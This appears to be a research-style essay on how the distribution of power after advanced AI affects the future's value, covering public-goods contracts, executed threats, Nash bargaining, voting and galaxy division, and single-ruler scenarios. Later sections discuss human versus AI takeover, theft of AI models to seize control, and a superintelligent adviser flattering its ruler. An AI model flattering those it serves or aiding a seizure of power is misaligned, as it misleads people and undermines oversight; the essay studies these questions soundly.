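Even under the agreement, each person would gain by cheating. Someone who secretly went back to spending $400 on basics and $9,600 on private projects would have a utility of about 755 instead of 505, because the shared good would lose only a tiny part of its funding. If everyone did this, everyone's utility would fall back to 260. Nobody can charge people for the satisfaction of knowing that distant strangers are happy, the way harbours could once charge ships for using a nearby lighthouse.

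One possible solution is an assurance contract, which commits people to pay only if enough others sign. If the contract requires everyone's signature, one person can block it by refusing, but if it requires only 90 per cent, each person may hope that enough others will sign. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor calculate how often such a contract would take effect if each person signed with the probability that makes signing and not signing equally attractive. It would take effect about a third of the time among 1,000 people who value the shared good at 1 per cent of their private projects, and 99 per cent of the time among 100 million people who value it at 0.1 per cent.

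If those 100 million people valued the shared good at only 0.001 per cent, a successful contract would still give each of them $900 worth of benefit for $1, but it would almost never succeed. The chance given in the article is 0.001 per cent, though its equation gives about 0.1 per cent. People may therefore not agree to a contract voluntarily even when everyone would gain a lot from it.

Better technology may not help people fund a shared good. If people could change their own minds, some might stop caring about the good so that nobody would ask them to pay. Others would then fund it without them, which is the outcome these people wanted before they changed their minds. But everyone has the same reason to do this, so the good might get no funding. This is an extreme version of Victoria's problem with Paul, because the organiser of a scheme needs to know what people would have wanted without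 it.

Davidson and his co-authors also cite a proof by Saijo and Yamato (2010) that some one-round voluntary schemes can't guarantee that everyone will contribute. They looked less closely at schemes with several rounds, in which people could see who had paid in earlier rounds. Social pressure can work, but probably only in communities of hundreds or thousands.

This leads them to favour a wide distribution of power under a government that can tax people and spend the money on shared goods chosen by vote. Private owners with total control of their galaxies would have trouble funding such goods, and so would millions of independent states. Taxes also have drawbacks, since they force people to pay for things they don't value and may leave the goods that minorities want unfunded. A government able to tax whole galaxies would also be an attractive target for anyone who wanted to rule alone, and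 the model leaves out that risk.

### When people's preferences have a different form

The model also assumes that people spend more on shared goods when each dollar achieves more. But Forethought notes that people who learn that some charities do far more good per dollar than they had thought rarely give a much larger share of their income. If everyone always spends 5 per cent on shared goods, those goods get 5 per cent of $100 trillion whether one person decides or 10 billion do, and an agreement changes nothing. MacAskill adds that billionaires give a barely larger fraction of their wealth to charity than the middle class. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor still consider linear preferences plausible, partly because people who have them would be more willing to trade safe resources near the Earth for riskier but larger ones far away, and so might come to own most of space. There is little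 evidence either way, because no one today makes choices about resources on the scale of a galaxy.

Suppose instead that each extra dollar matters less than the one before, for both private and shared goods. For example, let each of 100 people have the utility √x + √g, where x is their private spending and g is everyone's total spending on the shared good. A dictator with these preferences spends 50 per cent of his wealth on the shared good. If 100 people with equal shares decide separately, they spend about 1 per cent of the total on it, because each has only a little to spend and wants most of it for private use. If they can make a binding agreement, they spend about 99 per cent. With these preferences, dividing power without a way to cooperate is therefore worse for the shared good than having a dictator.

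A dictator may even do better than people who cooperate if private wants have a firm limit. Suppose a dollar of private spending is worth 1 up to $5,000 per person and nothing after that, while a dollar spent on the shared good is worth 5 × 10⁻¹², as before. The dictator spends $5,000 on himself and the rest of the $100 trillion on the shared good. If 10 billion people cooperate instead, their agreement makes each dollar given to the shared good worth only 0.05 to the giver, so they satisfy their private wants first. This takes $50 trillion and leaves $50 trillion for the shared good. With a limit of $10,000, they would have nothing left for the shared good.

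The case for sharing power therefore depends on what people want once they are rich. If their private wants have no limit, only an agreement among many people will fund the shared good. If those wants can be satisfied, one ruler uses up less on them than billions of people do, but this helps the woman only if he also cares about something she values.

### Which goods people would share

People may also cooperate in smaller groups. Take a nationalist who values a dollar spent on private projects at 1, a dollar that benefits his nation at 0.01, and a dollar spent on a good that everyone values at 0.0001. Suppose there are 10 billion people, and 1 billion are fellow nationalists. Forethought calculates that a dollar given under an agreement with the nationalists is worth 1 billion × 0.01, or 10 million, to him, while a dollar given under an agreement with everyone is worth 10 billion × 0.0001,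 or 1 million. He would do better to cooperate with the smaller group, so even widespread cooperation could produce many national monuments and very little of what humanity as a whole values.

People might also agree to fund things the woman considers worthless, such as the nature reserves in space that some environmentalists want, or worse than nothing, such as excessive punishment of wrongdoers. In either case, she would prefer that they had not cooperated and had spent the money on themselves. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor think such cases are unlikely to dominate, because most people's values are not directly opposed.

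A partial mismatch is more likely. Humans may care most about minds like their own, even if other kinds of mind could be much happier with the same resources. The model assigns 99 per cent of wealth to the shared good. If that good produced happiness half as efficiently as the best alternative, this wealth would be worth about 50 per cent of the maximum by the woman's values. At a hundredth of the efficiency, it would be worth about 1 per cent. The result in the model depends heavily on which good people choose, and only slightly on how much they care about it once enough of them take part.

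The argument can also work without people meeting or making a deal. This version relies on a theory of choice that treats your own decision as evidence about what similar agents will decide. If the universe contains very many such agents, choosing to fund a widely shared good is evidence that they will fund it too, while choosing a private project is evidence that they will choose projects you don't care about. Forethought calls this evidential cooperation in large worlds. Free-riding no longer makes sense, since someone who refuses to contribute should expect similar agents to refuse as well. Even a dictator might then fund shared goods, because his partners could include agents far beyond his own world. But he would have to accept this theory of choice, and his decisions would have to be linked to those of enough agents who share his wider values but not his private ones. Davidson, MacAskill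 and Taylor disagree with each other about how strong the effect would be.

### How threats can erase the gains

In an example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice commits to mistreating many animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. If he agrees, she spends the resources on things he doesn't value, and if he refuses, the animals suffer. Either way, he is likely to think the world would have been better without Alice. In an ordinary trade, by contrast, both sides can be glad of the chance to deal with each other.

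An *executed threat* is harm that one party carries out because another refused its demand. Alice gains nothing from hurting the animals, but she may have committed to it in advance so that the threat would be believable. The binding contracts that would make trade easier could therefore make threats more dangerous. Even if nobody carries out a threat, people with good values may lose resources to extortion, because they are less willing to threaten others in return.

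Ord considers a milder problem, in which someone starts eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. He doubts that this could make moral trade harmful overall, because people would stop offering to pay if they thought it made things worse. That answer works when refusing to pay removes the reason for the bad behaviour. It doesn't help Bob, because Alice has already committed herself and his refusal sets off the harm.

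How much harm an executed threat does depends on how one weighs good and bad. In an invented example, 10 per cent of all resources go toward things a person values, and 1 per cent goes to executed threats against those values. A unit of resources does as much harm when used for a threat as it does good when used well. The saturating values follow the same curve as before.

| Kind of value | Without threats | With threats |
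|---|---|---|
| Linear, harm and good weighted equally | 10% | 9% |
| Linear, harm weighted ten times as heavily | 10% | 0% |
| Saturating, harm subtracted from good before applying the curve | about 100% | about 100% |
| Saturating, harm and good counted separately, with equal limits | about 100% | about 0% |

In the last row, 1 per cent of resources is enough to push both the good and the harm close to their limits, so they cancel out. If the good had a limit and the harm had none, the total would be far below zero. So people who are satisfied by a small share, and therefore gain the most from dividing resources, can also lose the most to threats.

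If a small but meaningful fraction of resources goes to carrying out threats, MacAskill and Moorhouse think a future worth more than half the maximum is likely only on views that put an upper limit on value, let good offset harm, and don't weight harm heavily. On linear views, they are unsure such a future is likely even when good and harm count equally, because those views gain little from trade. The danger is greater if producing harm takes fewer resources than producing good.

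Cooperation may increase the danger from threats, because once a large group works toward a shared goal, someone can threaten all its members at once with something they all dislike. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor don't expect this to leave the group worse off overall by its own values, but they think it could be bad for people who care mainly about preventing suffering, because they bear the risk but get less of the benefit.

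Nobody knows how often threats would be carried out. Little has been published on the subject, partly because researchers worry that spreading their findings could encourage threats, and MacAskill and Moorhouse say they haven't studied it in depth. They think it is worth trying hard to prevent threats, even if that requires some sacrifice, but they doubt that every group would accept a legal system that reliably prevented them, or that such a system would last. A secure single ruler would have no rivals on Earth to exchange threats with, so threats mainly reduce the value of a shared future, although the ruler might do similar harm for other reasons.

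Suppose the woman sees a one-in-five chance that people will cooperate on a shared good that is half as valuable by her standards as the best use of the same resources. This contributes 0.2 × 99 × 0.5, or about 9.9 per cent of the maximum. Otherwise, her side has only the hundredth of resources that trade might bring it, which contributes 0.8 × 1, or 0.8 per cent. The rough total is 10.7 per cent, nearly all of it from the shared good. Now suppose 1 per cent of resources goes to carrying out threats against her values. That leaves her with 9.7 per cent if she weights harm and good equally, or 0.7 per cent if she weights harm ten times as heavily.

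## Choosing the collective procedure: voting, bargaining or dividing resources

The woman's total of about 10 per cent assumed that her side would own its resources and could trade them and join agreements to fund shared goods, which not every shared future would allow. A shared future might use majority voting, bargaining or private property, and people with the same values could lose very different amounts under each.

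### A thousand galaxies and three groups

Suppose there are 1,000 galaxies to allocate among three groups. Group A, 60 per cent of the population, wants one galaxy to live in and has no use for a second. Group B, 30 per cent, wants 100 galaxies left untouched. Group C, 10 per cent, has linear values like the woman's and wants to fill as many galaxies as possible with happy digital minds.

If everyone gets an equal share, A receives 600 galaxies, B 300 and C 100. A and B have all they want, with 799 galaxies left over between them, while C achieves 10 per cent of its maximum. If they can trade, C could buy the spare galaxies for a small favour, such as guarding B's reserve, because A and B have no use for them. C would then have as many as 899 galaxies, or about 90 per cent of its maximum, and nobody would be worse off.

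Suppose a majority vote decides which activities are legal. If A finds digital minds distasteful, it can ban them everywhere without giving up anything itself. C might still own 100 galaxies, but it couldn't use them for the only thing it values. Forethought compares such bans to the laws against MDMA and psychedelic drugs in most rich countries. Most people don't value these drugs much, a minority values them highly, and they are arguably not very harmful to society.

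| Procedure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division without trade | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Equal division, then trade | 100% | 100% | about 90% |
| Majority ban on what C values | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Nine people in ten get everything they want in every row, so they have little reason to care which procedure they live under. C would also find it hard to offer A enough to lift the ban. A gives up its spare galaxies for little in return because it doesn't need them, but if it really dislikes C's project, a small favour may not be enough to change its mind. A also has no large unmet want that C could satisfy.

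### When the other groups want more

The 90 per cent figure depends on A and B wanting nothing more once they have their home or their nature reserve. If some of their members then want as many extra galaxies as they can get, for monuments or for copies of themselves, those members won't sell, and C can buy only what the others own.

| Spare galaxies whose owners want to keep them | C ends up with | Share of C's maximum |
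|---|---|---|
| None | 899 | 90% |
| Half | about 500 | 50% |
| Nine in ten | about 180 | 18% |
| All | 100 | 10% |

A party that values each additional galaxy equally, however slightly, has no reason to sell one to C if all galaxies are alike. C can offer only other galaxies in return, and swapping one for another would help nobody.

Goldstein and Salib object that this kind of reasoning treats the total as fixed. One civilisation could specialise in propulsion and another in turning matter into computers. Both would gain, because more of the universe moves out of reach every year and faster ships would reach some of it in time. They are right that people with linear values can still trade in this way. But if specialisation doubles what everyone can do with a galaxy, C's 100 galaxies become worth 200 of the old ones, while the best possible future by C's values rises from 1,000 to 2,000.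 C is twice as well off but still gets only 10 per cent of the value of that best future. The gains do count when C compares a shared future with one under a ruler who would have fewer inventions to draw on.

Trade may also get harder once people have spread out. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* describes a hypothetical deal in which Earl, on Earth, devotes some resources to producing pure pleasure, and Andy, in the Andromeda galaxy, runs copies of Earl in return. From a great distance, a computer producing pleasure probably looks much like one running copies of Earl, so neither Earl nor Andy can easily tell whether the other is cheating. C would therefore do better to trade claims to galaxies before anyone leaves.

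### Who owns the first share

An equal share per person is only one possible starting point. *If stars were given out today* calculates what people would receive if stars were divided in proportion to present wealth. Assuming that humanity can reach 1,000 galaxies, someone with less than $10,000 would get about 3 per cent as many stars as the Milky Way contains. The 26 people with more than $50 billion would together get six galaxies, or 0.6 per cent of the total. Members of A would hardly notice the inequality. It would matter a great deal to C if the other groups have linear wishes, because C's share of the future would then equal its share of the wealth.

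*Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* (2026) objects to a scenario in which the distribution of wealth before AGI becomes permanent ownership of the cosmos, with some people buying up other people's galaxies. But such purchases are also how C gets from 10 to 90 per cent. A rule against them would protect people from selling their inheritance too cheaply, but it would also keep C at 10 per cent.

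Goldstein and Salib worry less about who starts with what. Rockefeller and Carnegie had enormous early advantages in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. Goldstein and Salib also argue against equal allocation, because splitting a resource among many owners raises transaction costs and lets a single owner hold out for more. They think clear, medium-sized holdings tend to work best, even if people get them by arriving first. They also note that when transaction costs are near zero, the Coase theorem predicts an efficient result whoever holds the rights at the start. But a result is efficient whenever nobody can gain without someone else losing. If one galaxy collector seized all 1,000 galaxies and wanted them for their own sake, not to sell for money as Rockefeller sold his oil, that would be efficient too, and C would have nothing.

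Governments could also keep the property in a fund and pay people dividends, an option that Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* contrasts with giving people capital directly. A dividend would give C an income but no say over how anyone uses the galaxies, and a majority that controlled the fund could use it to impose its ban.

All these schemes assume that property rights will survive the transition. *On Owning Galaxies* attributes that expectation to "a huge lack of imagination for the future". Whoever enforces the division could also undo it, so C's share is only as secure as the institutions that protect it.

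### Bargaining over everything at once

Instead of dividing first and trading later, the groups could negotiate a single agreement. The standard model of such a negotiation is the mathematician John Nash's. Each party's gain is its utility under the agreement minus its utility if the talks fail, and the parties choose the agreement that makes the product of their gains as large as possible. If larger groups should count for more, each gain is raised to a power equal to the group's share of the population:

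(gain of A)^0.6 × (gain of B)^0.3 × (gain of C)^0.1.

*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) applies this weighted version to a different problem, in which one person is unsure which moral theory is right. The theories act as the bargainers, and each one's power is her credence in it. The formula has two useful properties in either setting. Measuring one group's utility in different units doesn't change which agreement wins, so nobody has to compare A's satisfaction with C's. And a group can't gain influence by splitting into two factions with the same values, because the factions' powers add up to the original group's.

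In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, two parties can choose the first party's favourite option, worth 1 to it and 0 to the second, the second party's favourite, worth the reverse, or a compromise worth 0.7 to each. If failing to agree is worth 0 to both, the Nash bargain selects the compromise as long as neither party has more than 70 per cent of the weight. In a simple majority vote, a party with 60 per cent of the votes could choose its favourite and leave the other with nothing.

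The result depends heavily on the no-agreement point, which is what each party gets if the talks fail. A party that would do well without a deal can demand more. For example, suppose A values its first galaxy at 10,000 and each further one at 1. B values each of the 100 galaxies in its reserve at 100 if it is left untouched, and each further galaxy at 1. C values every galaxy at 1. Once A and B have what they want most, each additional galaxy is worth the same amount to all three parties, however many they already have.

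| If the talks fail | Galaxies C gets from the bargain |
|---|---|
| Nobody gets anything | 899 |
| A lottery weighted by population lets one group take everything | about 700 |
| Everyone keeps an equal share per person | 100 |
| A keeps one galaxy, B keeps its 100, and the rest stay unused | about 90 |

In the top row, A gains 10,000 from one galaxy and B gains 10,000 from 100. Another galaxy would increase either gain by only 0.01%, so the product of the gains rises more if it goes to C. With the lottery, A already expects about 6,600 without a deal, so an agreement adds less and A can hold out for another 199 galaxies. Under equal shares, one group can gain a galaxy only if another loses one, so there is nothing to agree on. In the bottom row, A and B already live as they wish, and the three groups divide the remaining 899 galaxies in proportion to their numbers.

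Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* points out that real bargains reflect the parties' power, even if people think everyone should have an equal say. If C had 1 per cent of the power instead of 10, it would get about 9 galaxies in the bottom row. A party can also improve its position by threatening to make things worse for the others if negotiations fail.

The choice of formula matters less when the parties can transfer something of value to each other. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* gives an example in which two people share a resource that both value linearly, and Nash's rule gives the same result as a well-known rival, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Even if the parties agreed on a formula, they would still have to agree on the no-agreement point.

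### Why timing matters

Each person has the same wants in the top and bottom rows of the bargaining table. The rows differ only in whether A and B had met their most important wants before bargaining began, and this changes C's result by a factor of ten. Forethought makes the same point about Nash bargaining in general, arguing that people who bargained now might settle for much less than they would once they were very rich and had only linear wants left.

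Another reason to bargain early is that nobody today knows what they would want after long reflection, so people might agree to be guided by some widely accepted way of reflecting. They may be less willing once they have reflected and know who wins. But an early bargain also commits people before they have learned anything, and C might be among those who later change their minds.

### Giving people what they want or asking what is right

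So far each group has been trying to get what it wants. Each person could instead say which future they think is best, and a procedure could combine their answers. In one method, due to John Kemeny and Peyton Young, each person ranks the options, and the result is the overall ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements with those individual rankings. Forethought contrasts this with maximising the satisfaction of preferences, and the two can give very different results for the three groups. If every member of A ranks the options in the same way, the Kemeny–Young method returns A's ranking, because A is a majority. C's rankings are counted, but C gets no galaxies. If the aim were to satisfy preferences, and A and B had no use for their spare galaxies, C could have 899.

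Pooling judgements is attractive when a question has a right answer. Suppose each of 101 people has a 60 per cent chance of being right about whether digital minds can be happy, and their mistakes are independent. The majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. If each person has only a 40 per cent chance, the majority will be wrong just as often. Goldstein and Salib expect this argument for democracy to weaken as technology makes individual predictions more accurate. The argument also fails if people vote to show loyalty to their social group, which Forethought lists as one way democratic decisions can go wrong.

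Whether C should want this procedure depends on how likely the others are to adopt its view. If they do, they might devote all 1,000 galaxies to its project, which is more than any trade would yield, but otherwise C could get nothing. Dividing the galaxies guarantees C something even if it never persuades anyone.

### Protections that limit the loss

Constitutions already protect minorities from votes like A's. Goldstein and Salib mention changing how votes count, as the United States Senate does, and putting some decisions beyond the reach of ordinary laws, as the Bill of Rights does. A right to create happy minds in one's own galaxies would protect C from the ban. If changing the constitution took two-thirds of the vote, A could remove that right with B's support but not alone.

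Federal division gives C a place where it makes the laws. In Goldstein and Salib's many-layered federation, the widest layer might forbid torture everywhere and leave the design of happy minds to each region. C would be sure of 10 per cent from its own 100 galaxies, and could buy more if the others would sell. The widest layer would still need enough power to enforce contracts and prevent cruelty, and A might try to use that power to impose its ban.

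Taxes for shared goods help C in different circumstances. Suppose A and B have linear wishes and won't sell, and a government takes a fifth of everyone's galaxies to spend on a moral public good. C gives up 20 of its 100 galaxies, and the shared good receives 200. If C values a galaxy spent on the shared good at half of one spent on its own project, the total value it gets rises from 100 to 180. C would break even at a tenth, because it contributes a tenth of the tax.

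But if C had already bought 899 galaxies, the same tax would take about 180 of them. C would then gain only if it valued the shared good at least about nine-tenths as much as its own project. So C should care most about free trade if its neighbours are easily satisfied, and most about taxes if they aren't. It needs protection from bans in both cases.

### Deep Democracy

In *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures* (August 2025), John proposed building AGI to serve a process that is "arbitrarily sensitive to every person's entire value function". He recommends it as the next-best option for people who won't align AGI to their own values, either because they can't, because they think it would be wrong, or because it would lead to a destructive race if everyone tried. His models include bargaining theory and quadratic voting, in which casting n votes on an issue requires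 n² credits.

Quadratic voting could protect C from the ban. Suppose there are 100 voters with 100 credits each. C's ten members care about nothing else, so each spends all 100 credits on 10 votes, giving C 100 votes. A's 60 members mildly dislike digital minds and spend one credit each, for 60 votes. If B abstains, the ban fails. But if A's members cared enough to spend four credits each, they would have 120 votes and the ban would pass, so C could still lose everything under a procedure that gives stronger preferences more weight.

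John wants a deeper process than this, in which whatever a person values will have some place in the future. He adds that if a few things are astronomically more valuable than everything else, giving everyone a say makes the future likely to contain some of them. This is a good argument against majority rule, under which C might get nothing. It is weaker against a gamble on sole control, because C's values are linear, so a guaranteed tenth is worth no more to C than a one-in-ten chance of everything. Deep Democracy does better for C only if C's chance of winning is below one in ten, the struggle would destroy some of the prize, or C can add to its tenth through trade.

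One reply to Deep Democracy is that it is good by definition until someone specifies the process. Few people would object to a process that responds fully to everyone's values, but any actual process has to make trade-offs between them. For example, every row of the bargaining table takes account of all three groups' values, yet C gets anywhere from 90 to 899 galaxies depending on the row. To estimate how much value she would give up for a shared future, a person needs to know the formula, the weights and what happens if the groups don't agree.

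She also needs to know who counts as a person. Goldstein and Salib warn that if every AI had a vote, anyone could create AI voters who shared their preferences, and whoever bought the most computing power would win elections. They suggest denying the vote to AIs built to serve particular people, capping the share of votes that AIs can hold, or limiting how fast AIs can reproduce. Each rule would change the groups' weights. If C could double its numbers by copying its members, it would have 20 of 110 votes instead of 10 of 100.

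### Waiting before deciding

It might be better to postpone the choice. Toby Ord and William MacAskill proposed a *long reflection*, a period in which humanity, safe from catastrophe, works out what a flourishing society would be before doing anything irreversible, such as settling distant stars. MacAskill thought this would be worth taking many centuries over. The delay would give C time to persuade the others, or to discover that it was wrong.

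Goldstein and Salib object that a liberal society would keep changing during a long reflection. If output grows by 3 per cent a year, it will be about 370 times larger after 200 years. Growth on that scale would transform society long before the reflection ended, so a society that wanted to prepare for such change would first have to block it. They ask whether this would require bans on AI development and space settlement. If the long reflection only means that people keep debating and revising their values, Goldstein and Salib think liberal societies have been doing that for centuries. An AI could perhaps do millions of years' worth of reflection in an hour, but people would then have to decide whether to obey its conclusions. If it could only argue its case like anyone else, it might not persuade them.

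The objection is strongest against a plan to pause development across the whole world. A society could let its economy grow and postpone only the decisions that are hard to reverse. *How to make the future better* suggests several limited delays of this kind. Countries could agree that restrictions on space resources will begin once the space economy reaches 1 per cent of the Earth's, or that nobody may travel beyond the solar system without international consent. New laws and institutions could expire after perhaps 20 years unless people renewed them. Thomas Jefferson proposed that every constitution and law expire after 19 years. These measures still require someone to stop a country or company that wants to go ahead. Goldstein and Salib would rather distribute property rights and leave the rest to markets.

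Even a limited delay would change the bargain. If everyone becomes 360 times richer while the galaxies remain unclaimed, A and B may satisfy their most important wants before the talks begin, which could leave C with 90 galaxies instead of 899. An agreement that expires every 20 years has the same weakness, because A and B can reopen it once they are rich. The groups could divide the claims early and postpone decisions about how to use them, which would secure C's share and give C time to reflect. But the division would have to be permanent, and people would be making it when they knew least about the galaxies.

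## Predicting what a single ruler would do

Under a single ruler, the woman's side would have no vote and no property it could be sure of keeping. Her share would depend on who the ruler was and what he wanted. Nobody can know that in advance, but she can make an estimate by starting with a simple case and then correcting it.

### A ruler picked by lottery

Suppose someone has linear values that one person in N shares exactly, and a lottery puts one person in control of everything. The winner spends all resources on what he values, so the lottery's expected value to her is 1/N of the maximum, the same as equal division without trade. If N is 1,000, she should expect 0.1 per cent of the maximum either way.

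The other value functions break this tie.

| Value function | Equal division without trade | Ruler picked by lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Logarithmic | about 67% | 0.1% |
| Saturating | over 99.99% | 0.1% |

A lottery gives everything or nothing, so how value grows in between doesn't matter. Someone with saturating values would give up almost everything she wants for a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting slightly more. Only people with linear values have any reason to consider the lottery, and trade gives them a reason to refuse it. Trade took Group C from 10 per cent of its maximum to about 90, but a ruler who already owns everything has little reason to sell.

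A real ruler would differ from the lottery winner. He would have come to power somehow, he would have superintelligent advice, and he would live with enormous power for a very long time. He might also not want everything he owned.

### Who ends up in charge

People who gain sole control are unlikely to be typical. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, expects them to be self-obsessed and to have "dark triad" traits, meaning narcissism, psychopathy and a readiness to manipulate others. He leans toward thinking that a takeover by a person would be worse than one by an AI, though he calls the piece a rough research note. One of his reasons is that people vary widely in how kind they are, so a process that favours the ruthless can give power to someone far less kind than average. Another is that people sometimes hurt others out of sadism or revenge, which he thinks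 is less likely in an AI.

A small group of cruel people can make up a much larger share of likely rulers. In the comments on *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?*, Seth Herd guesses that less than 1 per cent of humanity is sadistic toward most other beings, but he agrees that malevolent people are overrepresented in positions of power. Suppose the figure is exactly 1 per cent, and these people are ten times as likely as anyone else to end up in sole control. The chance that the ruler is one of them is then

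(0.01 × 10) / (0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 1) ≈ 9 per cent.

The factor of ten is invented, and nobody has measured the real one.

Selection could also make a like-minded ruler less likely, but this hardly affects the woman. If people who share her values are half as likely as others to seek power, her chance of getting such a ruler falls from 0.1 to 0.05 per cent. A higher chance of a cruel ruler matters more to her. In this report's first example, a rule she considered worse than extinction scored minus 20, so raising its chance from 1 to 9 per cent lowers her expected score by 1.6 points.

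The strength of the selection depends on the route to power. Forethought considers heads of state, military officials and AI project leaders the most likely plotters, and these groups are selected in very different ways. Herd points out that people often gain power because others find them trustworthy and cooperative, and he considers the powerful only modestly worse than average. A reply to Davidson in the LessWrong comments on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* describes a worse route, in which somebody steals a model that an AI company failed to protect. The ruler would then be someone able and willing to break into a large company or a government. Better security would therefore improve the pool of possible rulers, even if it didn't prevent one-person rule.

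Davidson also suggests, mainly with AI systems in mind, that the decision to seize power depends more on respect for law, property and other people's freedom than on long-term goals. If this is also true of people, those who seize power will lack such scruples, whatever their goals. They could be narcissists or idealists who believe their goals justify breaking the rules. An idealist may be kinder than a narcissist, but he probably doesn't share the woman's ideal.

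### Would an informed ruler find the right answer?

The lottery winner kept the values he started with, but a real ruler might reflect for centuries with a superintelligent adviser, discover what is good and then pursue it. In that case, it would hardly matter who became ruler.

For this to happen, there must be a moral view that people can reach from different starting points, and the ruler must want to look for it, find it, and act on it. If each of these four conditions has a 50 per cent chance, given the ones before, the chance of all four is about 6 per cent. That is about sixty times the lottery's 0.1 per cent, so for someone with linear values, most of the hope in a single ruler comes from *convergence*, the prospect that people with different starting views would reach the same one.

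In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that convergence of this kind is unlikely. They distinguish two ways of wanting to do good. One person wants to do whatever is best and would change course if she learned she was wrong about what that is. Another wants some particular thing, such as protecting nature, and happens to believe it is best. Only the first has a reason to accept whatever conclusion the argument supports, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think most people are closer to the second. Politicians, for example, usually choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to carry it out, not whether it is mistaken.

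Even people who trust their own reasoning may not want to act on its conclusions. For example, most people would buy their partner a birthday present even if they suspected that, after countless years of ethical reflection, they would no longer see why their partner's interests should count for more than a stranger's.

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. If it is correct, informed people are more likely to agree about what is right, but the truth may be very far from anything they want. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect most people would find this truth weird or even alien. Philosophers disagree about whether believing an act is right necessarily gives a person some motivation to do it. If it does, a ruler who likes his life has a reason to avoid learning what is right, just as people avoid being lectured about how much they should give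 to charity. If it doesn't, he can learn the truth and ignore it.

If anti-realism is correct, there is no such truth, and people will agree only if reflection happens to lead them to the same views. They start with different intuitions and also have to choose how to reflect. One person might give up an intuition for a simpler theory, while another keeps it and accepts a messier one. They may also differ in how far they are willing to move from their original views. Suppose ten such questions remain open, each with two defensible answers, and people's answers are independent. Two people would then agree on all ten about once in a thousand times, so the woman's odds would again be roughly those of the lottery.

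Today's moral agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem that a single ruler would come to share other people's values. People agree about health and wealth partly because these are useful for almost any purpose, and that reason weakens once everyone has plenty of both. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare moral reflection to a walk. Two people who leave the same spot and go ten metres in different directions are still close together, but after a hundred miles they may be far apart. Some past agreement also came from outside pressure, which a secure ruler would not face. For example, the Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

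Knowing that the ruler is human might help less than it seems. MacAskill and Moorhouse find it less plausible than it sounds that humans would converge with each other but not with aliens or AIs. If the best futures are a very narrow target, shared human preferences are too vague to guide everyone to it. Something about the world itself, such as much stronger arguments for the right view, would have to draw people to that view, and it would probably draw other intelligent beings too.

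Herd is more hopeful. In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026), the longer essay that accompanies the LessWrong debate, he expects most people to end up with something like libertarian utilitarianism, wanting everyone to be free and happy while keeping a lot of resources for their own projects. He bases this on common human motives and logic, not on moral realism.

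A commenter on the debate found this prediction far too specific. Herd also thinks a ruler is unlikely to choose a dull future and never change his mind. The commenter compared Herd to a Christian who can't imagine that anyone would choose a future without God and never try worshipping him. The commenter also argued that moral progress often comes from hardship, which a ruler could avoid forever. Few people would expect a three-year-old to grow into the best version of himself if he got everything he asked for and matured only when he asked to. The AI adviser's approach would matter too. One that kept pointing out contradictions might lead the ruler toward utilitarianism, while another might tell him, perhaps correctly, that he would be happier as a Confucian.

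Herd replied that he doesn't expect anyone to change their values. He thinks most people have more goodwill than ill will, and that a ruler would only have to tell his AI to make life better for people. This is easier to believe than convergence, but the woman would gain less if it were true. A ruler could do what Herd predicts by making eight billion people happy and leaving the other galaxies empty, which by her values would waste nearly everything.

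Convergence would also be a weak reason to prefer a single ruler, because other people can reflect too. If there is a 6 per cent chance that everyone would reach the right view, a shared future has the same 6 per cent chance of going extremely well. If instead each person has an independent 6 per cent chance, about 6 per cent of people will reach the right view and control about 6 per cent of resources. If value is linear in resources, this is worth as much as a 6 per cent chance that a single ruler reaches the right view. But among a hundred people with power, the chance that at least one reaches it is over 99 per cent, and those who do can trade with the others. For this reason, MacAskill and Moorhouse count concentrated power as an obstacle to the best futures.

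### Does secure power make people better or worse?

Herd's central claim is that perfect safety would make an ordinary, mildly kind person kinder. He accepts that power has usually corrupted people, but blames the struggle to get and keep it. Past rulers feared death if they fell, depended on other people's labour and listened to advisers who lied to please them. A ruler with an obedient superintelligence and no rivals would have none of these problems. Herd also thinks that circumstances strongly shape people's behaviour and, over time, their character.

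Herd gives a 90 to 99 per cent chance that one person's secure control of a superintelligence would turn out good or very good, and a 1 to 10 per cent chance that it would turn out very bad. By "good" he means that the people living in that future, and many of the most thoughtful people alive today, would approve of it. The woman's scale is different, because a future could win nearly everyone's approval and still achieve a small fraction of what is possible by her values. Herd grants that some of the futures he calls good might be a moral tragedy compared with the best ones.

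Suppose a good outcome in Herd's sense is worth 5 points to her and a very bad one is worth minus 100, as far below extinction as the best future is above it. With a 1 per cent chance of the very bad outcome, the expected score is 0.99 × 5 − 0.01 × 100, or about 4. With a 10 per cent chance, it is 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 100, or minus 5.5. Across Herd's range of 1 to 10 per cent, the expected value therefore goes from modestly good by her values to worse than extinction. He says his uncertainty is large, and nobody has a record of past cases that could narrow it.

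His opponent in the debate was Vladimir Slepnev, who posts as cousin_it. Slepnev argues partly from history and partly from what a ruler would want. A ruler rich enough to be generous without giving up anything he wanted could favor creatures he liked better than existing people. He could design new ones, or keep some of us and discard the rest. If he did care about everyone, he might still force his religion or ideology on them. Slepnev doesn't expect a wise adviser to prevent this, because rulers want advisers who agree with them. A ruler with a flattering AI may lose touch with reality and come to see other people as less important.

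Herd answers that a superintelligence would know when it was flattering someone. The ruler would have to ask for flattery and would remember asking, which would make it harder for him to fool himself. This is a good point about accidental flattery, but Herd admits in a footnote that people tend to avoid anyone who raises painful questions, and that this will lead them to ask their AI for flattery on purpose.

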